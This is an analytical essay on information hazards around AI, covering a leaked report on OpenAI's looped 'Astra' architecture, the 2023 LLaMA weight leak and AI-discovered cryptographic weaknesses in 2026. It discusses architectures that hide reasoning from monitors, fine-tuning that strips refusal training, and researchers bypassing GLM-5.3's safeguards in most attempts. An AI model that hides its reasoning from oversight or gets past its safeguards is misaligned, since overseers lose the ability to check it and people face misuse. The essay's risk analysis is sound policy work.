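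A lab that had both sets of results still couldn't be sure what would happen in a model with trillions of parameters. Such a lab resembles the undecided lab in the Q* example, which a credible report of success can persuade to pursue a technique. ByteDance was probably not undecided, since the *SMELT* paper is dated 10 August, three weeks before the article, and the company had therefore already invested in the idea. Outsiders had also speculated in the spring that Anthropic's Mythos model was looped, according to a reader's comment on the forum post about Astra.

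The news may even have misled some rivals. In *OpenAI Astra and Looped Transformers*, a note from 2 September, Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". He later wrote that Astra's strength probably came mainly from better training recipes and data. If he is right, a lab that copied the loops to match Astra would have copied one of the less important parts.

### How the news spread

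Chinese readers had the technique's name, the paper and a description of its three-part design within a day. Zhidongxi also reported a developer's estimate that recurrent depth could let OpenAI train a 10-trillion-parameter model that performed like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion, or match an ordinary 10-trillion-parameter model with 7.25 trillion. Another developer was amazed that OpenAI had made the technique work and hoped open models would adopt it.

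The estimate lost its caveats as it was repeated. The original post, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, called the underlying ratio of 1.38 "just an example" taken from an academic paper, and guessed that the real figure lay between 1.3 and 1.7. The 1.38 ratio was not based on information about Astra. Zhidongxi also said that Huginn could perform like a model with 50 billion parameters. In Geiping and colleagues' paper, the 50 billion figure describes how much computation the model uses at its highest setting, not how well it performs.

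On 3 September another Chinese outlet, Xinzhiyuan (新智元), called the technique a real trump card for OpenAI but noted that the company hadn't invented it (*OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光*, 2026). Raschka's long explanation soon appeared in Chinese, in Jiqizhixin's (机器之心) *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. By then, most of what circulated was public research that people were reading because of the leak.

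The most prominent adoption came on 23 November, when the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.4 with a looped transformer. Xinzhiyuan's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) presented the release as part of a contest over model design that Astra had set off in September. Zhipu may well have started work before the September article appeared, so the order of events doesn't establish that the article influenced it. The release came only 83 days after the article, which is a short time to redesign, train and test a flagship model, and Nanbeige's developers had found that training a looped model from scratch works better than converting an existing one. Even if Zhipu had already started, the news could have persuaded its managers to continue.

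Open research also continued. *ARLoop* (2026), a November paper, presents fully open looped models and tests their design at up to 370 million parameters. It compares them with earlier academic designs, including Geiping and colleagues', so it belongs to a line of work that began before the leak. Looping was far from universal among new models. In *Blog and Notes*, Raschka's one-line summary of a survey of ten open-weight designs from October mentions attention mechanisms, hybrid layers and mixtures of experts, but not loops. This is weak evidence, since such a short summary leaves a lot out.

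In early December, *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) described a looped version of Alibaba's Qwen 4. Titus, an individual developer, added the loops, not Alibaba. If one person can add loops to a finished model whose weights are freely available, the technique can spread well beyond the few companies that train frontier models. But Titus, too, could have found everything he needed in published papers.

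### Converting an efficiency gain into lead time

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much time a leaked technique could save a rival. Suppose the technique reduces the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of k. Suppose also that other improvements make the whole field g times more efficient each year. After t years, ordinary progress has multiplied efficiency by g to the power t. The lead time is the value of t at which ordinary progress would have delivered the same gain:

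g^t = k, so t = ln k / ln g

With k = 1.38 and g = 3, the lead time is 0.322 / 1.099 = 0.29 years, or about three and a half months.

The value of 3 for g is an assumption. The eight-month halving time that RAND's researchers cite corresponds to a g of about 2.8, which would make the lead time 3.7 months. That estimate only runs to 2023, and progress may have sped up since. If g were now 10, the same technique would save only 1.7 months, because everyone would catch up sooner.

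The value of k is a bigger problem, because the developer's 1.38 is a ratio of parameters and the formula requires a ratio of computing power. The number probably comes from Schwethelm and colleagues, who estimated that running a block of layers r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. For two passes this gives 2^0.46, or about 1.38. But two passes take twice as much computation as one, so effective size grows by less than computation does.

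In their example with four passes, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, a parameter ratio of 1.41 in its favour. But training it took as much computing power as training an ordinary model with a billion parameters, or about 1.7 times as much as training the model it matched. In terms of computing power, k was therefore about 0.58, and a rival who adopted this design would have fallen behind.

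*SMELT* gives a proper compute ratio. It estimates that looping saved 6.8% to 18% of training compute, which corresponds to a k of 1.07 to 1.22.

| Basis for k | k | Lead time if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's estimate (a parameter ratio, so not strictly valid here) | 1.38 | 3.5 months |
| *SMELT*, smallest saving | 1.07 | 0.8 months |
| *SMELT*, largest saving | 1.22 | 2.2 months |
| Schwethelm and colleagues, four passes | 0.58 | None (a setback of about 6 months) |

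The results in the table vary because much depends on the details of the design. *SMELT* found that looping only the middle layers worked better, and that running them twice was better than three or four times. Schwethelm and colleagues gained considerably more from each pass by adding parallel channels between the loops, though still not enough to match separate layers. A rival would have had to get such choices right, guided mainly by academic papers.

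None of these figures measures what OpenAI gained. Astra is presumably far larger than any model in either study, and OpenAI may have found a better recipe. A ratio of training compute also leaves out one of looping's main attractions, that a model with fewer weights needs less memory to run. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a rival can use the technique immediately and wouldn't have adopted it anyway. A lab that needs two months to test a new design, or was already going to try it in its next training run, gains less than the formula gives. Pachocki also said that OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture in future, which would limit how long the leak could remain an advantage.

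The article probably saved model builders somewhere between no time and a few months. The formula leaves out the harm that most worried the safety researchers. If many labs adopt recurrent depth and keep adding passes, people may lose a way of checking what AI agents are doing. This could matter a great deal even if no lab gains more than a few weeks on another.

### Whether the article had to name the technique

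The Information's sources could have expressed their concern without naming recurrent depth. They might have said that OpenAI had changed Astra's design so that more of its computation left no written record, and that people inside the company were worried even though it had limited the change. Adler and Wildeford could have reacted in much the same way, since they objected to the loss of readable reasoning, whatever caused it. This vaguer account would not have pointed rivals to a particular paper, but it would still have carried some idea hazard. Looping was a well-known way to add computation between tokens, so some rivals would have guessed the technique.

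The vague version would have left outside experts much less able to judge how serious the problem was. They couldn't have told a looped transformer, which limits the hidden work per token, from a design that lets unwritten reasoning accumulate across a whole answer. The forum post's conclusion that the situation was less gloomy than the first reactions implied depended on this distinction. Raschka could challenge the article's claim about hidden reasoning because he knew which technique it was and could point to a public model that used it. Greenblatt could ask about the dial only because he knew the design might have one. Without the technique's name, the public would have had to choose between believing anonymous insiders and believing a company that called the reporting confused.

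Some of the most useful facts for judging OpenAI's conduct wouldn't have helped a rival build anything. Outsiders needed to know how much deeper Astra's computation was than that of earlier models, whether OpenAI could increase the depth after training, and how well monitors performed on the finished system. Pachocki's reply gave the first of these in one sentence, and the system card gave part of the third. Outsiders could also have asked whether OpenAI had assessed the risk before it changed the design. Zhidongxi mentions researchers' recommendation that developers make such an assessment before adopting a design that makes reasoning harder to monitor, and that they keep a written record of the decision. A source who revealed that OpenAI had skipped this assessment would have given a regulator something definite to investigate.

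Naming the technique was easier to defend because the idea was already public. Experts could consult years of papers, and rivals learned only that a technique described in one of them worked. If the technique had been unpublished, its name and a short description might have given rivals the idea itself, and outside experts would have had no earlier research to check the safety concern against.

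## Leaked model weights: LLaMA in 2023

When the weights of Meta's LLaMA language model leaked in March 2023, anyone with a powerful enough computer could run the model as soon as they had downloaded it. By contrast, a rival who read about recurrent depth in the Astra article still had to design and train a model that used it.

### Why nobody can take weights back

Weights contain the results of training, so anyone who had LLaMA's leaked weights could build on the model without repeating the training. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that Meta used about 82,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train the smallest version. Researchers at Stanford then needed only 24 GPU-hours to turn that version into a model that followed instructions. Meta's training took more than 3,000 times as much computation.

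A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because anyone can copy and redistribute them. Fine-tuning can also often undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

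### From application form to 4chan

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented it as a way to help researchers who lacked large-scale computing infrastructure. The licence allowed only noncommercial research, and Meta decided case by case whether to grant access to applicants from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories. Meta published the accompanying paper openly, reporting that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

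Successful applicants received the weights themselves. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that on Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent link to them on the anonymous message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that the unknown person responsible was one of the approved applicants, which would mean that nobody had to break into Meta's computers.

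Meta didn't deny the leak. A spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Meta also sent a takedown request to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and one user's copy went offline, but this didn't affect copies people had already downloaded. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but available to every malicious actor who looked for it.

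### What people built with LLaMA

At first, running the model took expensive hardware. On 10 March, the developer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. It used quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory. Reducing the weights from 16 bits to 4 shrank the 7-billion-parameter version from about 14 gigabytes to about 4, including the extra data needed to interpret the rounded weights. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the 13-billion-parameter version on his laptop on 11 March. He had expected to wait years before he could run a model like GPT-3 at home. By 13 March, other people had got the smallest version working, very slowly, on a phone and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap miniature computer).

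That day, the Stanford team released Alpaca. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023, *Alpaca*). The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and covered only single instructions, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally good in general.

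VentureBeat reported that Stanford had obtained LLaMA through Meta's research licence, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. The team published its data and training recipe but asked Meta for guidance before releasing any weights. People who had downloaded the torrent could follow the recipe without waiting for that release. Taori and colleagues recognised that the recipe carried its own risk, an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, because it showed that such a model was feasible to build. They judged that the benefits to research were greater.

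On 30 March LMSYS, a group of researchers mainly from American universities, released Vicuna. They had fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, for around $300. LMSYS doesn't say how it got LLaMA, but academics could apply for access, so Vicuna probably didn't need the leak either.

Members of the public did need the original LLaMA weights to run Vicuna themselves. To comply with Meta's licence, LMSYS released the first version as "delta" weights, the difference between each number in Vicuna and the corresponding number in LLaMA. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warns that users have to add the delta to the original weights before it will work. This would have limited Vicuna to people Meta had approved, but after the leak anyone willing to download the torrent could use it.

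The case of llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on laptops, was similar. Meta had shared LLaMA's code, and an approved researcher could have written the program without the leak, but far fewer people could have used it if only approved researchers had the weights. The leak therefore affected how many people could use these projects more than who could build them.

### The senators' letter and the reply

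On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to prevent this. They also objected to the model's lack of safeguards. ChatGPT refused a request to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it.

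The senators asked nine questions, most of them about Meta's decisions before and after the leak. They wanted to know whether the company had assessed the risk that LLaMA would reach unauthorised people, how many researchers it had approved, and how it had vetted them. They also asked why Meta hadn't kept the model on its own servers and let researchers use it there, and what it had done since the leak to track misuse. Two questions were about whether Meta trained its models on its users' personal data.

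Supporters of open models thought the senators were exaggerating the danger. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was less capable than the largest commercial models and not dramatically bigger than existing open models. He thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was reproducing LLaMA's training data for an open project, said spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, worried that senators could use such letters to intimidate developers without passing a law. Some critics suspected OpenAI or Microsoft was behind the letter, but they offered no evidence.

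The senators acknowledged that open models can help safety research and competition. They objected that Meta seemed not to have considered the risks before it shared the weights, and the fact that LLaMA turned out to be fairly harmless doesn't answer that objection.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science. In July 2023 the company released Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

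### How much harm the leak did

Many people predicted that criminals would use LLaMA. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", as quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Willison added romance scams, fake news and automated radicalisation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more concerned that someone might discover a dangerous ability in a model that had already spread widely.

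Three months after the leak, the senators cited only two examples of trouble. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches. Stanford had also taken down Alpaca's public demo, which the senators attributed to false and troubling answers. The second example isn't a harm from the leak, since Stanford had authorised access to LLaMA. The Alpaca team also gave hosting costs and weak content filters as reasons for ending the demo.

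Such a short list doesn't show that misuse was rare. A fraudster who runs LLaMA on his own computer leaves no record with Meta, and his victims can't tell which model wrote the message. The evidence is better on how much the leak added to what people could soon have obtained anyway. Meta released Llama 2 about four and a half months after the torrent appeared. By early June, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered even better than LLaMA. He concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. On his view, the leak gave the public this level of capability about three months early.

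These estimates assume that the later releases would have happened without the leak. If enthusiasm for llama.cpp and Vicuna helped persuade Meta to open up Llama 2, the leak had a larger effect than estimated. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported within days of the leak that Meta would continue its open research, which suggests that the leak did not change the company's plans. But Meta could have continued that research by sharing models only with approved researchers, so the leak may have had some influence on its decision to release Llama 2 more widely.

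LLaMA was also well behind the best models. Even Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a combined measure by the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models didn't close that gap until July 2024. A criminal who wanted the most capable model in 2023 would have done better to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards.

### Why a similar leak could be worse in 2026

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are now much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates of the gap in *Open-weight models*. AISI has separately measured the gap in skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

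| Source | Period | Ability | How far open models trailed closed ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the cyber gap has grown. Together, the estimates suggest that if a frontier model's weights leaked today, the public would gain its abilities perhaps four to seven months early. That is about as long as the time between the LLaMA leak and the release of Llama 2, but that much early access could now lead to far more damage.

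The reason is that defenders need those months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. The company first gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). If the weights had leaked that month, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws at the same time.

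In August, Zhipu introduced GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, by Abdullahi, reported that Zhipu held back the weights at first while it completed safety work. Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making GLM-5.3 look unsafe, but others have also found it capable of serious attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, by Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), describes experiments at Epoch AI in which the model worked backwards from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

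In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, quotes his earlier prediction that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked, with more attacks but no sudden collapse in security. His main evidence was that little seemed to have changed in the month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights. After a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, he largely stood by this view but admitted he was nervous about it.

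Lambert is right that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. But by the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months repairing software with help from closed models, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had obtained Mythos in April.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article responded that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

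The argument that a leak only gives people access a few months early is weakest for biological weapons. People can't protect themselves from a new pathogen by installing an update, and a public release five months later would not undo an attack that had already happened. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This does not show that its answers would help someone build a weapon.

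A developer that plans to publish weights can first test how dangerous they could be. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. That gave the company some reason to think publishing gpt-oss would add little danger. A thief does no such test, and may take a model the developer had decided was too dangerous to publish.

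Frontier labs now often limit who can use their riskiest models and keep the weights to themselves. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. Meta also approved LLaMA's users, but it let them download the weights. Customers of a closed model send their requests to the developer's system, so a dishonest customer may misuse the model but has no weights to post on 4chan. Hackers, or employees with access to the servers, could still take the weights. The Center for AI Safety suggested in 2023 that developers hide a different mark in each copy they share, as film studios do with advance copies for critics. A mark could deter leakers or help identify them, but it couldn't undo a leak.

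### Reporting poor security without releasing weights

The person who posted LLaMA exposed no wrongdoing. Supporters valued the leak because it widened access to the model. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that such access would help scientific and commercial experiments. Meta could have provided those benefits by publishing the model itself, as it later did with Llama 2. The weights were useless for holding the company to account because they contain no record of who assessed the risks or what managers decided.

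The leak led the senators to ask about Meta's precautions, but an employee could have raised the same concerns before it happened. She could have told a regulator how the company vetted applicants, whether it marked each applicant's copy, and whether anyone had warned that the weights would spread. Emails and access records would have supported her account without disclosing the weights.

The same applies to an employee who finds that a frontier lab has left its weights poorly protected. If officials doubt that he could reach the weights file, he can show them the access settings or give them the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents. The lab can check that the hash matches, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. An independent inspector could also test the weakness on the lab's premises, using a dummy file in place of the model.

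## Dangerous discoveries made by models: the encryption warnings of 2026

In 2026, unreleased AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. Someone who studied the same mathematics with a different model, or no model at all, might find them too. Keeping the models' weights secure therefore couldn't contain the danger.

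Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Banks, hospitals and phone makers may take years to replace a method that turns out to be weak, so they need warning long before criminals or foreign governments can exploit it. But the warning also shows attackers where to look, which makes it an attention hazard in Bostrom's terms. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) described the challenge as warning the public "without fueling panic or helping adversaries".

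### What the government and the companies announced

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American government's main code-breaking organisation and helps protect the government's most sensitive computer systems. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) urged the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, but didn't say which.

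Operators were to list everywhere they relied on cryptography, make sure new equipment could accept updates, and plan to replace hardware that couldn't. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agency also told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move. A cryptographer quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

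The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short statement on 3 December telling organisations to speed up their own moves and promising a faster timetable for retiring older methods. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) complained that NIST named no algorithms and seemed not to address the private discoveries at all. NIST's statement expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, apparently in reference to separate research that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

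That research describes a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, so Anthropic could publish it with little risk. But the papers came out two days before the NSA's warning, and many people confused the two.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI cleared up some of this confusion in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months and promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had expected to take several more years to replace the cryptography in their own systems, but now planned to finish by mid-2027.

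The companies withheld their methods, the exact dates of their discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms. BagheeraAltered's security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026) noted that they also hadn't said what an attack would cost or whether it would require a quantum computer. Withholding the methods has an obvious safety reason, but the case for withholding the dates is weaker. The dates might hint at how hard the weaknesses were to find, but without them outsiders can't check whether the companies reported the weaknesses promptly.

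### What anonymous sources added

Reporters learned about private discussions that the official statements left out. On 30 November, before the NSA's warning, The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. It had made the request weeks earlier, before rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken a major cipher.

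The Financial Times reported separately that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies, not the lattice papers, had prompted the NSA's warning. The companies confirmed this in their statement of 5 December.

The next day, VandeHei (2026) wrote in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the affair went back to private talks that began in the summer. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies believed they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, but had not done so. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and compared its hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime".

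The companies' admission that they had found weaknesses is consistent with VandeHei's claim that they hadn't cracked encryption. Cryptographers may call a cipher "broken" once someone finds an attack that needs much less computation than its designers intended, even if nobody can yet carry it out.

Reuters published its own report on 6 December, based on two anonymous sources. As reprinted in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), it described three rules that the NSA was considering:

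- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances to do sensitive cryptography research.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.
- Companies would limit what their commercial users could do to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The clearance rule would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of many encryption programs and eventually failed.

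Accounts differ on whether the labs stopped their research. Reuters' sources said that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had complied. Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause, and their joint statement used the present tense to describe testing their models' cryptographic abilities. These accounts may be compatible, because a company could stop looking for new attacks and still test each model before releasing it. When Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI pointed to the joint statement, while the NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond.

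### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test of whether an organisation is replacing its cryptography soon enough. It compares three periods, all counted in years from today:

- x is how long the data must stay secret.
- y is how long the organisation needs to change its systems.
- z is how long it will be until someone can break the current cipher.

The data are exposed if x + y > z.

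Suppose a hospital has to keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to change its systems, and uses a cipher that will last another 12. Records it encrypts with the old cipher in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but anyone who has copied them can read them from year 12. Those records are exposed for 10 + 7 − 12 = 5 years.

In this example, records the hospital encrypts today are safe because they only need to stay secret until year 10. The problem starts with records encrypted after year 2. An attacker can copy these while the cipher is still sound and store them until it breaks, and changing the hospital's systems later won't protect the stolen copies. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose.

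The table shows how the result changes with the timing of a warning and the secrecy of the method.

| Case | x | y | z | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 10 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| The hospital hears the warning a year late and finishes a year later | 10 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| The hospital hears early and finishes in 2 years | 10 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Someone publishes the method, and attackers break the cipher in year 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

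In the last case, the hospital also spends two years using a cipher that attackers can already break, so they can read new records immediately.

To replace its cipher sooner, the hospital needs to know that the cipher may fail earlier than expected and which replacement is safe, but not how the attack works. Publishing the method would let attackers break the cipher sooner without making the systems easier to change. This is the main argument for warning people early while keeping the method secret.

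This approach is hard to apply because outsiders can't estimate z without technical details. If they expect the cipher to fail sooner than it will, they may rush the change. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing, and points out that a botched change can itself take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the change a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

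Some organisations did act quickly even though the method wasn't public. Cloudflare, which helps run many websites, moved its target for completing the change from 2029 to 2027. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one widely used type of key for website certificates on 15 March 2027. However, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the company had received a briefing, so its response doesn't show how well the public warning worked on its own.

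Other owners can't speed up much. The NSA warned that the cryptography a device uses to check its built-in software may be difficult to update during the device's lifetime. For such a device, y could be the whole time the owner keeps it. x hardly matters because secrecy isn't the issue. If y is greater than z, an attacker may be able to forge a software update that the device accepts as genuine.

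### Why ordinary vulnerability disclosure fails

Security researchers usually report software flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher privately tells the software's maker about a flaw and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The maker sends users a fix, and the researcher then publishes the details. If the maker does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway when the deadline passes, so the maker can't use secrecy to avoid fixing the problem.

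This works much less well for a mathematical weakness:

| Step | A flaw in one program | A weakness in the mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | The researcher tells the program's maker | No single company is responsible for the method |
| Deadline | The maker can usually act within weeks or months | Some owners need years |
| Fix | Users install an update | Many organisations must each change their systems, and some must buy new hardware |
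| Publication | Users who have updated are safe | Older devices and stolen data may remain vulnerable |

NIST comes closest to being the vendor because it sets the standards, but it can't update browsers or replace hardware. Browser makers, website operators, certificate issuers and equipment manufacturers all have to act. Telling all of them the details would make a leak almost certain, but telling only a few would give those few a head start. According to Soghoian, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and those who speak publicly risk losing access to information about one of the most important events in their field.

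Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the government, but the NSA has a reason to leave such weaknesses unrepaired, because it breaks codes as well as defending against code-breakers. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Soghoian's complaint to Reuters that outsiders can't tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

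He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and concedes that only people with access to classified information can answer. There is no public evidence that it did. The agency warned people publicly in this case, and VandeHei says it did so sooner than even the companies expected.

A warning can reveal a lot even if it names no algorithm. Within hours of the NSA's new guidance, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared it with the agency's standing recommendations. From the methods it singled out, he inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web's traffic, were probably broken or significantly weaker than experts had thought. The NSA could hardly have avoided this, because useful advice about what to replace first also hints at where the weakness is. A software update can also expose a flaw,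 as the Firefox experiments showed, but users can protect themselves by installing it.

Partial briefings create further clues. Prince urged people not to ignore the news and advised them to assume that it affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods on today's web. Shostack recounts in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026) that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Defenders choosing which systems to change first had to compare hints from people who might not know the facts.

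A deadline could still be useful if it set when the old encryption must be retired. Chrome's March deadline does this by requiring websites that depend on the affected keys to replace them. NIST's promised timetable could do the same for more systems. The discoverers could then publish their method some time after the last important deadline, though they would still have to consider old devices and stolen data.

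### Careful disclosure or slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports close coordination between AI labs, security agencies and cryptographers over discoveries that threaten systems in use (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She accepts that the discoverers may need to withhold details while others assess the danger and prepare a defence, but she objects to slowing the research itself.

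Goldwasser argues mainly that cryptographers trust a method because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. If the labs stop trying, weaknesses remain but defenders know less about them. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a handful of companies, so a pause by legitimate researchers wouldn't stop their adversaries. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

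According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials had a different worry, which was that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. A pause reduces this risk because China can't steal discoveries the labs haven't made. The fear is reasonable, given that the labs are largely responsible for their own security. But it is also a reason to secure the research better, which the small team that the NSA reportedly proposed could do without ending the work.

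A pause matters more when foreign rivals are close behind. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead. They may not apply, because a gap in general ability is weak evidence of the gap in a specialised field, and Chinese labs may not be looking for the same weaknesses.

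OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast on 6 December that officials were right to decide "who sees what when", and that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the proposed restrictions would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans couldn't.

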